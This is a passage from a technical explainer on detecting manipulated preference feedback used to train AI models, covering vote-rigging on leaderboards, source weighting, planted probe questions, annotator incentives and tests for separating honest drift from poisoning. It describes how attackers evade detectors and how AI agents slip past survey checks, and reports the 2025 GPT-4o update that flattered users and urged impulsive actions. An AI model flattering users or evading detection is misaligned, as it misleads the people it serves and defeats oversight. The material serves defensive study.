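The test would also fail in the running example. If past votes split evenly between shorter and longer answers, each vote for the shorter one adds at most 1.39 to the total, while the threshold rises by about two per vote, so an account that always chose the shorter answer would never reach it. The test detects votes that used to be rare, and votes for shorter answers already made up half the feed. *SciArena* (2025), a leaderboard for answers about scientific literature, adopted the same test.

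In these tests, both leaderboards identified users by IP address, the number assigned to an internet connection. Everyone in an office may share one address, and a single person can use several. *3D Arena* (2025), which ranks systems that generate 3D objects, requires a login. It flags voters whose choices differ so much from the community's consensus that this would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 times. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts. Chance alone should produce fewer than one, so these voters were unusual, but nobody knows how many were dishonest or how many false accounts passed. On a question where opinion is evenly split, a threshold this strict could not flag a voter who always chose the same side until the 17th vote.

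Attackers can also adapt. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated a defence that suspends users after a long run of identical votes. It removed 80% of the crudest attack's gain in rank, even when the threshold was 100 identical votes in a row. They then tried a likelihood test by Huang and colleagues, which measures how probable a user's whole sequence of votes would be for a normal user. When simulated attackers mixed in some ordinary votes, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attackers kept more than 85% of their gain.

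Huang and colleagues had already found that an attacker could avoid this test by copying the public ranking on comparisons that didn't matter. Their remedy was to publish a slightly scrambled ranking, so that anyone who copied it would stand out. More scrambling caught more attackers but made the published ranking less accurate.

An attacker can spread votes over many accounts, so Min, Pang and colleagues also tried a filter that ignores identity and discards any vote for a heavy underdog. Their most effective attacks still gained at least six places. A worse flaw is that the filter can hide changes in taste. If 75% of people used to prefer the longer answer and the filter discards votes against any favourite above 70%, it discards every vote for the shorter answer, however many people come to prefer it.

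In late 2026, Fleisig and colleagues recommended verified logins and checks for voters whose choices always help the same model. They said manipulation is still hard to detect when a group shares the work or when each person falsifies only some votes. Planted questions and synchronised voting times may expose some of these groups, but feedback may still contain manipulated votes even when no accounts are flagged.

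### Weighting whole sources instead of judging accounts

A developer can judge how useful each source of votes is without deciding who is honest. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) gives a method for this that needs a small trusted reference set and a label on each untrusted example recording its source. A source could be a vendor, an app or a group of accounts opened in the same month.

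The method first measures how far each source is from the reference set. For source i, the discrepancy is

dᵢ = the largest value, over all predictors h, of |error of h on source i − error of h on the reference set|.

A source has a large discrepancy if some predictor does well on it and badly on the reference data, or the reverse. With votes on length and only two predictors, "always the shorter" and "always the longer", the discrepancy is the difference between the source and the reference data in the share of votes for the shorter response. If those shares are 58% and 50%, the discrepancy is 0.08.

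The method then chooses a weight wᵢ for each source, with no negative weights and a total of 1, to minimise

Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the number of examples from source i. The first term is small when most of the weight goes to sources that resemble the reference set. The second is small when the weight is spread in proportion to the amount of data, which reduces random error. Konstantinov and Lampert derive both terms from an upper bound on the final model's error.

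The constant λ controls how evenly the weight is spread. When λ is very large, every example counts equally, regardless of source. When it is close to zero, all the weight goes to the source nearest the reference set, or to the reference set itself if the developer includes it as a source. The method picks λ by cross-validation, training on part of the reference set and testing on the rest, and then trains the final model on the weighted data.

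In the first large test of source weighting, the learner had to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews for each of 957 products. It had 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of every other product. Source weighting had an average error of 0.289, compared with 0.301 for the trusted reviews alone and 0.312 for all the data together. Three methods based on medians did worse than using all the data, with errors of 0.325 to 0.329. Source weighting therefore improved only slightly on the trusted reviews alone. The reviews of other products were also honest and merely less relevant, as when a review of a USB drive is used to learn about reviews of a novel.

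The second test used deliberate damage. Konstantinov and Lampert divided photographs of animals into one trusted group of 500 and 59 untrusted groups of 500, then corrupted up to all 59. They used six kinds of corruption, including blurring the images, shuffling the labels and setting every label to the same value, which is close to always voting for the shorter answer. With 85 attributes to predict, such as whether the animal is black, that made 510 comparisons at each level of corruption:

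| Corrupted sources out of 59 | Clear wins over using all data | Clear wins over the trusted set alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 505 |
| 30 | 370 | 487 |
| 50 | 468 | 442 |
| 55 | 479 | 325 |
| 59 | 484 | 0 |

The other comparisons were ties, and the method never clearly lost to either alternative. When every source was corrupted, it did about as well as using the trusted set alone, which is the best result that could be expected. Unlike the median-based methods, it does not need most sources to be honest, because it uses the trusted set to judge which ones are reliable.

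However, the corruptions did not come from an attacker who knew the method. Such an attacker could spread false votes evenly over all channels, putting every channel at 58%. The discrepancies would then be equal, and the weights would favour no channel. Each source must also supply enough votes to measure. With ten votes from one account, the random error on its share is about 16 points, so a developer would do better to weight channels or groups of accounts than individual accounts.

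The method fails differently when preferences really change. Suppose the 20,000 comparisons come from five channels of equal size, and raters in three of them still split evenly. Phone users have really come to prefer the shorter answer 70% of the time. In the fifth channel, honest raters split evenly, but 40% of the votes are false and favour the shorter answer, which also brings its share to 70%. Its share across all five channels is 58%. If its share in the reference set is 50%, the phone channel and the poisoned one have the same discrepancy of 0.20, so the method must give them the same weight. For any λ below about 22, that weight is zero. The developer then concludes that people still split evenly, although the honest share has risen to about 54%.

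A fresh reference set doesn't fix this. If it represented all current users, it would be at about 54%, and both channels would still differ from it by 16 points. The method downweights any group that differs from the reference, which always includes the first group to change its mind.

Using a separate reference set for each channel would solve the problem. Trusted phone users would choose the shorter answer about 70% of the time, matching their channel, while trusted raters from the poisoned channel would split evenly. With a 20-point gap, about 50 trusted votes from a channel would reveal the mismatch 80% of the time.

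## Planting questions with known answers

A separate reference set for every channel takes up a lot of trusted people's time. Probes (planted questions with known answers) take less of that time per answer, because untrusted raters answer them during ordinary work and trusted people only have to write or check them. Probes can show whether raters are reading the responses they judge, and whether they still judge a standard pair of responses as they did a month ago.

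### Building probes

A planted question should look like any other comparison in the preference feed, with a prompt and two answers. To make one, a developer can copy a good answer and make the copy clearly worse, for instance by changing 17 × 6 = 102 to 17 × 6 = 112. Software then puts the pair at a random place in a rater's queue, records the vote and keeps that vote out of the training data.

For *SemStyle* (2018), a project on writing image captions in a particular style, the researchers labelled a few clear cases by hand to use as test questions. CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing platform, mixed these into the tasks and required workers to get at least 70% of them right. The researchers revised or removed test questions that workers kept failing, and made new ones from ordinary questions that all three annotators had answered the same way.

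Both habits are riskier with preferences. When a pair splits opinion evenly, three people will all agree by chance 25% of the time, so their agreement is weak evidence that the pair has a right answer. Raters may also start failing a probe because its answer has gone out of date, as the labels in an old anchor can. Trusted people should therefore judge the probe again before the developer deletes it.

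The shorter answer should be the right one in exactly half of the probes, so that a rater who always picks it scores only 10 out of 20. If the shorter answer were right in 16, the same rater would score 16 without reading anything. An honest rater who merely prefers short answers still does well on a balanced set, because that preference doesn't stop them from noticing a wrong sum.

### Fixed and sensitive probes

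The right answer to a fixed probe doesn't depend on taste, because one of the two responses contains a factual or arithmetic error. A sensitive probe is a matter of taste, such as a choice between two correct responses of 40 and 120 words. No single vote on it is right or wrong, but the developer knows how votes on that pair used to split and expects the split to change if preferences drift.

Suppose raters normally get 95% of fixed probes right and split evenly on sensitive ones. Various causes would then move the results as follows:

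| What happened | Correct on fixed probes | Choosing the shorter answer on sensitive probes |
|---|---|---|
| Honest preferences moved to 58% | 95% | 58% |
| An attacker with 16% of votes gets facts right and otherwise picks the shorter answer | 95% | 58% |
| A script with 16% of votes always picks the shorter answer | 88% | 58% |
| Random clickers cast 16% of votes | 88% | 50% |
| The feed contains different prompts, but nobody's judgment changed | 95% | 50% |

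If neither result changes, raters are judging standard pairs as before, and the rise to 58% probably comes from the pairs in the feed or from somebody altering stored votes. An attacker who recognises the probes could also produce this pattern.

If results change only on the fixed probes, raters have become careless or a probe has a faulty answer. Like other random errors, carelessness can't explain a rise that starts at 50%.

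A change in both suggests that people or scripts are picking the shorter answer without reading. The developer can check this by splitting the fixed probes into those where the longer answer is right and those where the shorter one is. The script in the table would lower accuracy to about 80% on the first group and raise it to about 96% on the second, whereas random clickers would lower it to 88% on both. Tired raters who skip long answers could produce the same pattern as the script, so a failed probe doesn't prove an attack.

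A change in answers to the sensitive probes alone is the hardest result to interpret. Honest drift, AI-induced preference change and a careful attacker all produce it. So would raters who let a language model choose for them, if a new version of that model chose shorter answers more often.

Neither kind of probe is enough by itself to identify the cause of the shift. Fixed probes alone give 95% whether preferences moved, a careful attacker arrived or nothing happened, and sensitive probes alone give 58% in each of the first three rows. Using both rules out the script, but the developer still can't tell honest change from the careful attacker. That requires trusted people to answer the same sensitive probes. Their share should also rise if the change is honest and general, and stay near 50% if it is an attack.

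These comparisons pool answers from many raters, so they don't require many probes per person. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 88% on fixed probes, each period needs about 235 independent answers. Detecting an eight-point shift on sensitive probes takes the usual 613. If probes make up 5% of a feed of 20,000 comparisons a week, they supply 1,000 answers a week, which is enough for both.

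### Scoring one rater

A developer may also want to decide whether to accept a particular rater's votes. One simple rule gives each rater 20 fixed probes and rejects anyone who gets 15 or fewer right. An honest rater with 95% accuracy makes one mistake on average, and the rule would reject about three in 1,000 such raters. It would reject about 99.4% of raters who click at random.

This test is worse at catching raters who are careless only some of the time. A rater who reads half the questions and guesses the rest is right 72.5% of the time and passes about a third of the time.

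A rater who lies about only one topic is even harder to catch. Suppose an attacker votes falsely on medical questions and honestly on everything else. If two of the 20 probes are medical, the attacker can get both wrong and still pass 94% of the time. With ten medical probes, the attacker can't score above ten. The probes therefore have to cover the suspected topic, and the developer should check the score for that topic as well as the total.

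In the running example, the suspicious topic is length. An attacker can limit votes for brevity to pairs in which both answers are correct. Fixed probes don't cover these pairs, because neither vote would be an error. Sensitive probes do, but rejecting individuals for their answers to them would mean rejecting people for their taste.

Passing a simple attention check shows that a respondent read the instruction, but reveals little about whether their other answers are honest. A Pew Research Center study of 62,639 survey respondents identified "bogus" ones by signs such as approving of everything, regardless of the question. When an attention check told people to choose "Silver" from a list, 84% of the bogus respondents did so.

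### The square-root rule

Every probe uses up a vote that could have gone to a real question. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance between probes and real questions for tasks where people estimate a quantity, such as a price. In their simplest model, each estimate is the true value plus the worker's personal bias plus random noise. The developer gives each worker k probes to measure their bias, subtracts it from their other answers and averages the results.

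If each worker answers ℓ questions in total, the expected squared error is proportional to

(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k).

More probes shrink the numerator, because they measure the bias better, but they also shrink the denominator, the number of useful answers. The squared error is smallest near k = √ℓ, so about ten of the questions should be probes for a worker who answers 100. Using either one probe or 50 instead of ten would raise the squared error by about 65%.

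The developer needs fewer probes if it also scores workers by how well they agree with one another on the real questions. The best number of probes per worker is then about ℓ/√N, where ℓ is the number of answers per worker and N is the number of real questions. With 100 answers per worker and 10,000 real questions, one probe per worker is enough. But this saving depends on the right model of how workers err. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler ran a method that assumed no personal biases on simulated workers who had them, the best number of probes rose to almost half of all questions. When they scored workers on probes alone, the best number still followed the square-root rule for that method, and the results were more accurate.

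In tests on real estimates, the rule predicted the best number of probes well for 386 people forecasting the margins of American football games. It predicted too few for 155 students guessing the prices of household goods, though the extra error was small.

The rule is only a starting point for a preference feed, because it assumes numerical answers and workers who are biased but not malicious, and it is meant to give the best combined estimate rather than to catch liars. A rater who judges 400 pairs would get 20 probes, as in the scoring example. A rater who judges 100 would get ten. Rejecting raters with seven or fewer correct would then exclude 1.2% of honest raters and miss 5.5% of random clickers. An account with ten votes would get three probes. A random clicker gets all three right one time in eight, so small accounts are again better judged in groups.

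### When raters aim for the pass mark

The 20-probe calculation treats a rater's accuracy as fixed, but paid raters can adjust their effort to the test. Raters who know the pass mark can guess on about a fifth of the questions and still pass 83% of the time, even though guessing lowers their accuracy from 95% to about 85%.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* using a principal–agent model, the standard economic model of hiring somebody whose effort the employer can't see. The company first offers base pay plus a bonus for passing a test on n probes. The annotator then chooses how much effort to make, weighing the chance of the bonus against the work. In one version, effort is the probability θ that the annotator treats a comparison carefully. A careful vote follows the preferences of the general population, and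 a careless one is a coin flip.

In ordinary testing, where a person's quality doesn't depend on the test, the chance of wrongly failing somebody above the pass mark shrinks exponentially as the number of probes grows. In the principal–agent model it shrinks only as

Θ(1/√(n log n)),

where Θ means "at this rate, up to constants". Suppose 20 probes wrongly fail 10% of good annotators. At an exponential rate, 80 probes would fail about 0.01%. At the slower rate, ignoring constants, they would still fail about 4%.

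The reason is that a longer test makes it safer to do less. Suppose each probe gives a score with mean θ and variance 1, and the annotator receives a bonus B if the average score is at least τ. A little more effort raises the expected bonus by

B√n × φ(√n(θ − τ)),

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution. The annotator adds effort until this gain falls to c, the cost of a little more effort. Solving for the annotator's safety margin gives

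θ − τ = √[(log n + 2 log(B/(c√(2π)))) / n],

which shrinks roughly as √(log n / n). The annotator therefore moves closer to the pass mark as the test becomes more precise, and the chance of falling just short is about c/(B√(n log n)). The company can raise the pass mark to get the effort it wants, but some annotators who make that effort will still lose the bonus by bad luck. Annotators who dislike risk will want higher pay in return.

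Paying in proportion to the score avoids a sudden jump in pay at a pass mark. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that with proportional pay, the company's loss from not seeing effort shrinks as 1/n, and that no other contract makes it shrink faster. Liu, Cai and colleagues find the same rate for proportional pay but note that a pass mark gives the company clearer control over how hard annotators work.

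Both analyses concern people who want to earn money with less work. An attacker who gains from changing the model may not care about the bonus and may answer every fixed probe carefully.

### Choosing probes for preference data

Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using "a few tens or up to a hundred" probes, and they draw two criteria for choosing them from their model. Probes should have highly certain answers, because on a question that divides people evenly, a thoughtful vote looks the same as a random one. The probes should also resemble the ordinary questions, or annotators can work carefully only on the probes.

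To find them, Liu, Cai and colleagues run a reward model over the unlabelled pairs and keep those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets they checked, when they took the tenth of pairs the reward model was most certain about, it agreed with the existing labels on more than 90% of them. Human experts can then review the candidates.

If the feed may already be poisoned, the reward model used in this procedure should be trained on data that predate the suspicious votes or come from a different source. A model trained on false votes for brevity could score a short answer above a better long one with high confidence, and the resulting probe would penalise honest raters. The procedure also can't supply sensitive probes, because it discards the pairs on which people disagree.

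Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their criteria with 90 annotators on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. Each annotator chose the safer response in each of nine pairs. Seven pairs were ordinary questions, chosen to have fairly clear answers so that the researchers could measure accuracy. The other two were probes. For 45 annotators, these were pairs on which the reward model's confidence exceeded 99.99%. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both probes right.

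| Type of probe | Accuracy on ordinary questions, both probes right | Accuracy, at least one probe wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic probes separated careful from careless annotators better, as the theory predicts. But the advantage is only 4.1 points, and with 45 people answering seven questions each, its standard error is at least about five points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that realistic probes work better than instructions. It also can't show how much the bonus improved anyone's work, because everybody had the same one, and it didn't include annotators who were trying to poison the data.

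If few questions have answers that are certain, Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest checking whether annotators make the same choice when they see a pair again. This check allows for differences in taste, but it would miss an attacker who always votes for the shorter answer, because those votes are consistent.

### Keeping probes useful

Probes lose their value once raters can tell them from ordinary questions, which colluding workers can do. The basic defence is to rotate the probes. In *SemStyle*, no worker saw the same probe twice, which also limited how many tasks each worker could do. With 1,000 probe answers a week, retiring each probe after 20 uses would require 50 new probes a week. Only some of the sensitive probes should be replaced at a time, as with the pairs in a trusted set.

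Software can create the new fixed probes by inserting known kinds of error into answers that people have already checked. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann et al., 2021) cites a 2011 study in which this approach produced more probes without raising costs. The inserted errors have to vary, or raters could learn to look for one kind of mistake and ignore the rest.

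A developer can also reveal some probes by telling raters straight away whether they answered correctly. Hettiachchi and colleagues tried this with workers who drew boxes around faces in photographs. They compared five common ways of improving quality, including bonuses and splitting up the task, and only the visible probes helped. Their best version tested workers at the start and throughout the job, with warnings and bonuses that depended on the results. Its results were 7.5% more accurate than those without visible probes and 5.7% more accurate than those from a basic version with them.

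Visible probes suit factual errors. But raters would learn last month's majority view from feedback on sensitive probes, which could hide the drift that the developer wants to measure. The evidence also comes from a task with right answers and from workers who presumably wanted to do it well, and feedback won't make an attacker answer honestly.

AI agents are a newer problem because they can complete surveys while evading nearly all existing detection methods, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study funded by Prolific that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In a trial, Prolific's detector had flagged all 125 surveys completed by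 AI systems and none of the 124 completed by people. But a detector that wrongly flags 2.4% of human responses would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of 124. Prolific has a financial stake in the result, and Sean Westwood, the Dartmouth political scientist who first demonstrated the threat, objected that outsiders can't examine the tool.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found much higher rates. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI detection tests on seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk of using language models to help with written answers. Those figures mostly reflect people pasting in text, and none of the participants used an agent that operates the browser. The choice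 of platform matters a great deal, but these studies don't settle how common AI agents are.

Newer checks use tasks that people still find easier than AI agents do. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, compared online participants with AI agents and people in a laboratory. In one of their checks, respondents must type four numbers shown in a short video. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that 98% of Prolific respondents passed, compared with 17% of 240 agent runs. That gap may close as agents improve, so the developer should keep testing the check against current agents.

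Celebi and colleagues also recommend recruiting in two stages, first running a short study open to many people and then inviting back only those who gave high-quality data. As with any filter on raters, the entry test has to stay the same before and after the shift.

Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and adding open-ended questions designed to expose AI use. A preference vote is a single click, so keystroke records would reveal little unless raters sometimes had to explain their choice in writing. Blocking copy and paste lowered data quality on Mechanical Turk, so it is no substitute for these measures.

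## Comparing the shift in trusted and untrusted feedback

Comparing trusted and untrusted answers to sensitive probes can separate honest drift from a careful attack. The differential shift test applies the same idea to the whole feed by comparing how far trusted and untrusted votes moved over the same period.

### How the test works

The developer needs two waves of votes, one from before the rise and one from after it. In each wave, trusted people judge a random sample of the pairs in the feed, so both groups face the same mix of topics and length differences. Let U₀ and U₁ be the shares of untrusted votes for the shorter answer in the two waves, and T₀ and T₁ the trusted shares. Then

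ΔU = U₁ − U₀, ΔT = T₁ − T₀, and D = ΔU − ΔT.

The developer separately tests the hypotheses that there was no drift (ΔT = 0) and that the groups did not diverge (D = 0). If the trusted people use the assistant, ΔT also includes any influence it has had on them.

| ΔT | D | Example, in points | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not significant | Not significant | ΔU = 1, ΔT = 0 | Little changed, or the trusted sample is too small to show what did |
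| Significant | Not significant | ΔU = 8, ΔT = 8 | Honest preferences changed |
| Not significant | Significant | ΔU = 8, ΔT = 0 | False votes entered the feed, or only the feed's raters changed |
| Significant | Significant | ΔU = 14, ΔT = 6 | Honest preferences changed, and false votes exaggerated the change |
| Significant | Significant and negative | ΔU = 0, ΔT = 8 | Honest preferences changed, and opposing false votes hid it |

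The test should run on a schedule, because a developer who runs it only when the feed shifts will miss the case in the last row.

D compares changes rather than levels, so a constant amount of contamination cancels out. If an attacker had been holding the feed at 50% and then stopped, ΔU would be 8 and ΔT would be 0, the same as if an attacker had just started. The developer can tell the two cases apart by checking the trusted share. If it was 58% in both waves, the feed was wrong before the rise and is now accurate.

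### The running example with 613 trusted labels

Suppose the developer has 613 trusted labels per wave, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point shift. The share in the feed rises from 50% to 58%, while the trusted share rises from 50% to 51%.

| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔU | 8 points | 0.5 | 7.0 to 9.0 | below 0.001 |
| ΔT | 1 point | 2.9 | −4.6 to 6.6 | 0.73 |
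| D | 7 points | 2.9 | 1.3 to 12.7 | 0.016 |

The divergence is significant, but honest preferences may still have moved by several points in either direction. If false votes for brevity explain the whole divergence, they make up about 14% of the feed (3% to 23% across the interval for D). Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the trusted labels, so the standard error of D would still be about 2.9 points with ten times as many untrusted votes.

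The result would be harder to interpret if ΔT came out between 2.3 and 5.6 points. Neither test would then reject its hypothesis, even though at least one of the two hypotheses must be false, because ΔU = ΔT + D and the feed clearly rose. When honest change accounts for exactly half the rise, both tests fail to reject about 43% of the time. To show that honest change and false votes both contributed to an eight-point rise, the developer would need at least 1,240 labels per wave.

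The test of D is still needed when ΔU is significant and ΔT is not, because the groups' shifts may not differ significantly from each other. With ΔU = 8 and ΔT = 4, only ΔU is significant, but D is 4 points with a standard error of 2.9, which is not significant.

### Showing that drift is small

In the worked example, the developer can't conclude from a non-significant ΔT that honest preferences stayed the same, because a small enough sample will almost always give a non-significant result. With 50 labels per wave, the test would miss a real eight-point shift about 87% of the time. *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Design* (2021) warns about the same problem in economics, where analysts can "pass" a check for differences because their standard errors are large.

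An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof, so the data must show that the drift is small. The developer chooses a margin m, below which drift is too small to matter, and tests the hypothesis that the drift is at least m in either direction. Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence that the drift is small. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one against a rise of m or more and one against a fall of m or more. At the 5% level, both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the drift lies between −m and m.

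In the example, that interval runs from −3.7 to 5.7 points, so the developer can rule out a drift of six points but not one of five. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (Dette and Schumann, 2023) suggests reporting the smallest margin the data support if there is no obvious one to choose in advance. Here, that margin is 5.7 points.

With 613 independent labels per wave, the interval extends 4.7 points on each side of the estimate, so no result could show that drift was below four points. If there is really no drift, an 80% chance of showing that it is below four points requires about 2,700 labels per wave. Lowering the limit to two points requires about 10,700. Repeated comparisons also narrow the interval. If 613 people judged the same pairs in both waves and 12% changed their answer, it would run from −1.3 to 3.3 points, which is within the four-point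 limit.

### The equal-movement assumption

D measures corruption only if the two groups would have moved together without it:

expected ΔU without corruption = expected ΔT.

The comparison assumes that, without poisoning, the untrusted feed and the trusted panel would change by the same amount, even if they start at different levels. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. They use it in difference-in-differences studies, which estimate a policy's effect by comparing the change in a group that experienced it with the change in a group that didn't. Here the feed is the affected group and the trusted panel is the comparison group.

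The assumption can fail if the two groups change at different times. Suppose users' preference for brevity rises by one point a week for eight weeks, and expert panellists follow the same path four weeks later. At week eight, ΔU is 8 and ΔT is 4, so D is 4 even though there is no attacker. By week 12 the panel has caught up and D is back to zero. If the experts lead, D is temporarily negative, as it would be if an attack were hiding a real change. Waiting helps identify a lag, although an attacker may also stop after a few weeks.

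The groups may also contain different people. In the earlier example of a panel with too few phone users, D would be 4.8 points with no attacker. Even an identical change in taste can produce a divergence if the groups start far apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the change in reward that moves a group from 50% to 58% moves a group at 90% only to about 92.6%, so D would be 5.4 points. Comparing changes in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), would remove this particular difference.

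Changes in topic are a third problem. Suppose 70% of people prefer the shorter answer to factual questions and 45% prefer it elsewhere. If factual questions grow from 20% to 52% of the feed, the overall share rises from 50% to 58% although nobody's judgment has changed. A panel still judging last month's pairs would not move, so D would be 8. A panel judging fresh pairs from the feed would also move by 8, so D would be zero, but the developer might mistake the new mix of questions for drift.

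### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI's users and expert testers disagreed about a new model even though no attacker was involved. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

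Before OpenAI launched the update, its standard evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version, those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, meaning excessive eagerness to please, and OpenAI had no deployment test that measured it. The company had to choose between the users' signals and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update.

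The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. The company called the launch "the wrong call". It initially assessed that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

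OpenAI's explanation mentions no fake accounts, though a developer who treated every divergence as poisoning would have searched for them. Users and testers were judging different things. A thumbs-up records whether a user liked a reply, while the testers also considered whether the model reflected the values in OpenAI's published guidelines. Users also differ in what they want. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, noted that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users.

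OpenAI could not have calculated D from this evidence, because the testers gave impressions rather than votes on matched pairs. A divergence can still be a reason to investigate before anyone can estimate its standard error. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.

### Making the comparison fairer

Reweighting the panel can correct for known differences between the groups, such as too few phone users. The target proportions should come from a reliable count of users, because the feed may include the attacker's accounts. If false accounts posing as phone users inflated the feed's share of phone users, matching the panel to the feed would move the trusted result in the attacker's direction.

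**A pre-period check** applies the same test to two waves from before the rise, when D should be zero. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes this as common practice in economics, where researchers usually take a non-significant result as a good sign. Dette and Schumann recommend an equivalence test instead. Suppose the earlier D was 1 point with a standard error of 2.9. The developer can then conclude only that the groups' earlier movements differed by less than 5.8 points. If they differed by 5.8 points during the rise too, corruption would account for only 1.2 of the 7 points in the running example.

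The check is stronger when there are more earlier waves. Dette and Schumann offer tests for the largest, average and root mean square differences across those waves. The average can be misleading because differences of +5 and −5 cancel out. No test of past waves can guarantee that the groups would have kept moving together afterwards, especially if a new release arrived in the same week as the rise.

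**Separating prompts from judgments** deals with changes in topic. Let w₀ and w₁ be a topic's share of the feed before and after the rise, and s₀ and s₁ the shares of votes on that topic that favour the shorter answer. Adding over topics,

ΔU = Σ(w₁ − w₀)s₀ + Σw₁(s₁ − s₀).

The first sum is the effect of the new mix of prompts, and the second is the effect of new judgments. Suppose factual questions grow from 20% to 36% of the feed, while the share choosing the shorter answer rises from 70% to 74% on factual questions and from 45% to 49% on all other topics. Each sum is then 4 points. The developer can calculate the second sum for each group with the same topic weights and use the results in the differential test.

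*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the same decomposition to explain why a model's errors increase. It also tests whether the model has become much worse for any sufficiently large subgroup, which an average can hide. If medical questions made up 5% of a preference feed, false votes that moved the share on those questions by 40 points would move the overall share by only 2 points. Users must choose in advance the smallest subgroup and the smallest shift worth flagging, because people learn to ignore alarms that constantly report trivial changes.

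### When topics are too crude

Two prompts on one topic can differ in many other ways. A kernel two-sample test compares whole distributions, such as numerical representations of the text, using a function k that measures how similar two items are. Its statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), where

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are independent draws from one dataset, and y and y′ are independent draws from the other. The MMD is large when items resemble others in their own dataset more than items in the other dataset. For suitable kernels, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. When the data are yes/no votes, the MMD is a constant times the difference between the two datasets' shares of yes votes, so using a kernel provides no information beyond that difference.

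Working out how large an MMD could arise by chance usually requires reshuffling the data many times. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) avoids the reshuffling by using a variant of the MMD that follows a standard normal distribution in large samples when the data's distribution has not changed.

An MMD computed on prompts alone can't detect a change in how people judge them. Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic (2026), in *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings*, bring together several conditional versions of MMD, which compare the distribution of responses given the input. One measures the difference at each input and averages the results. All of them require the two datasets to cover the same range of inputs. Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, identify the inputs on which average responses differ,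 so a developer could look for the kinds of prompt where trusted and untrusted judgments disagree.

*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) uses two ordinary classifiers to predict which of two datasets an example came from. One is given only the input, which here would be the prompt and the two answers. The other is also given the label, which here would be the vote. The difference in their prediction loss on new examples estimates how much the vote reveals about the dataset once the input is known. If people judge the same inputs the same way in both datasets, the true value is zero, however much the mix of inputs has changed.

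Oda compared ten measures on 202 pairs of datasets. Only this method and a nearest-neighbour estimate of the same quantity perfectly separated changed labels from changed inputs. The nearest-neighbour version began to fail at 64 dimensions, while the classifiers still worked at 256 after a switch to a stronger type. This matters for text because its numerical representations often have hundreds of dimensions.

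An eight-point change in preference produces only a weak signal with this method, though. On identical inputs, a move from 50% to 58% gives a true value of only 0.0032, on a scale that runs to 0.69. In one of Oda's benchmarks, the estimates ranged from −0.002 to 0.002 when the labelling rule had not changed. A low value is also inconclusive when the classifiers can easily tell the two sets of inputs apart, because few inputs are then comparable enough to show a change in judgment. Oda recommends deferring the decision in that case.

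A developer could apply this to the differential test by comparing trusted with untrusted votes in each wave. A gap that appears only in the second wave would correspond to a non-zero D.

### Watching the streams continuously

A developer who ran a 5% test on fresh data every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential tests control this risk by treating evidence as winnings from a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the data have shifted. If nothing has changed, no bet is profitable on average, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore check after every vote and raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

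Conformal test martingales place these bets on how each new observation ranks among earlier ones. In the standard version, new observations join the comparison set, so after a shift the unusual ones gradually start to look normal. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, keep the comparison set fixed, which gives it the same role as a trusted anchor. Each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by

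1 + κ[η(p − ½) − |η|b],

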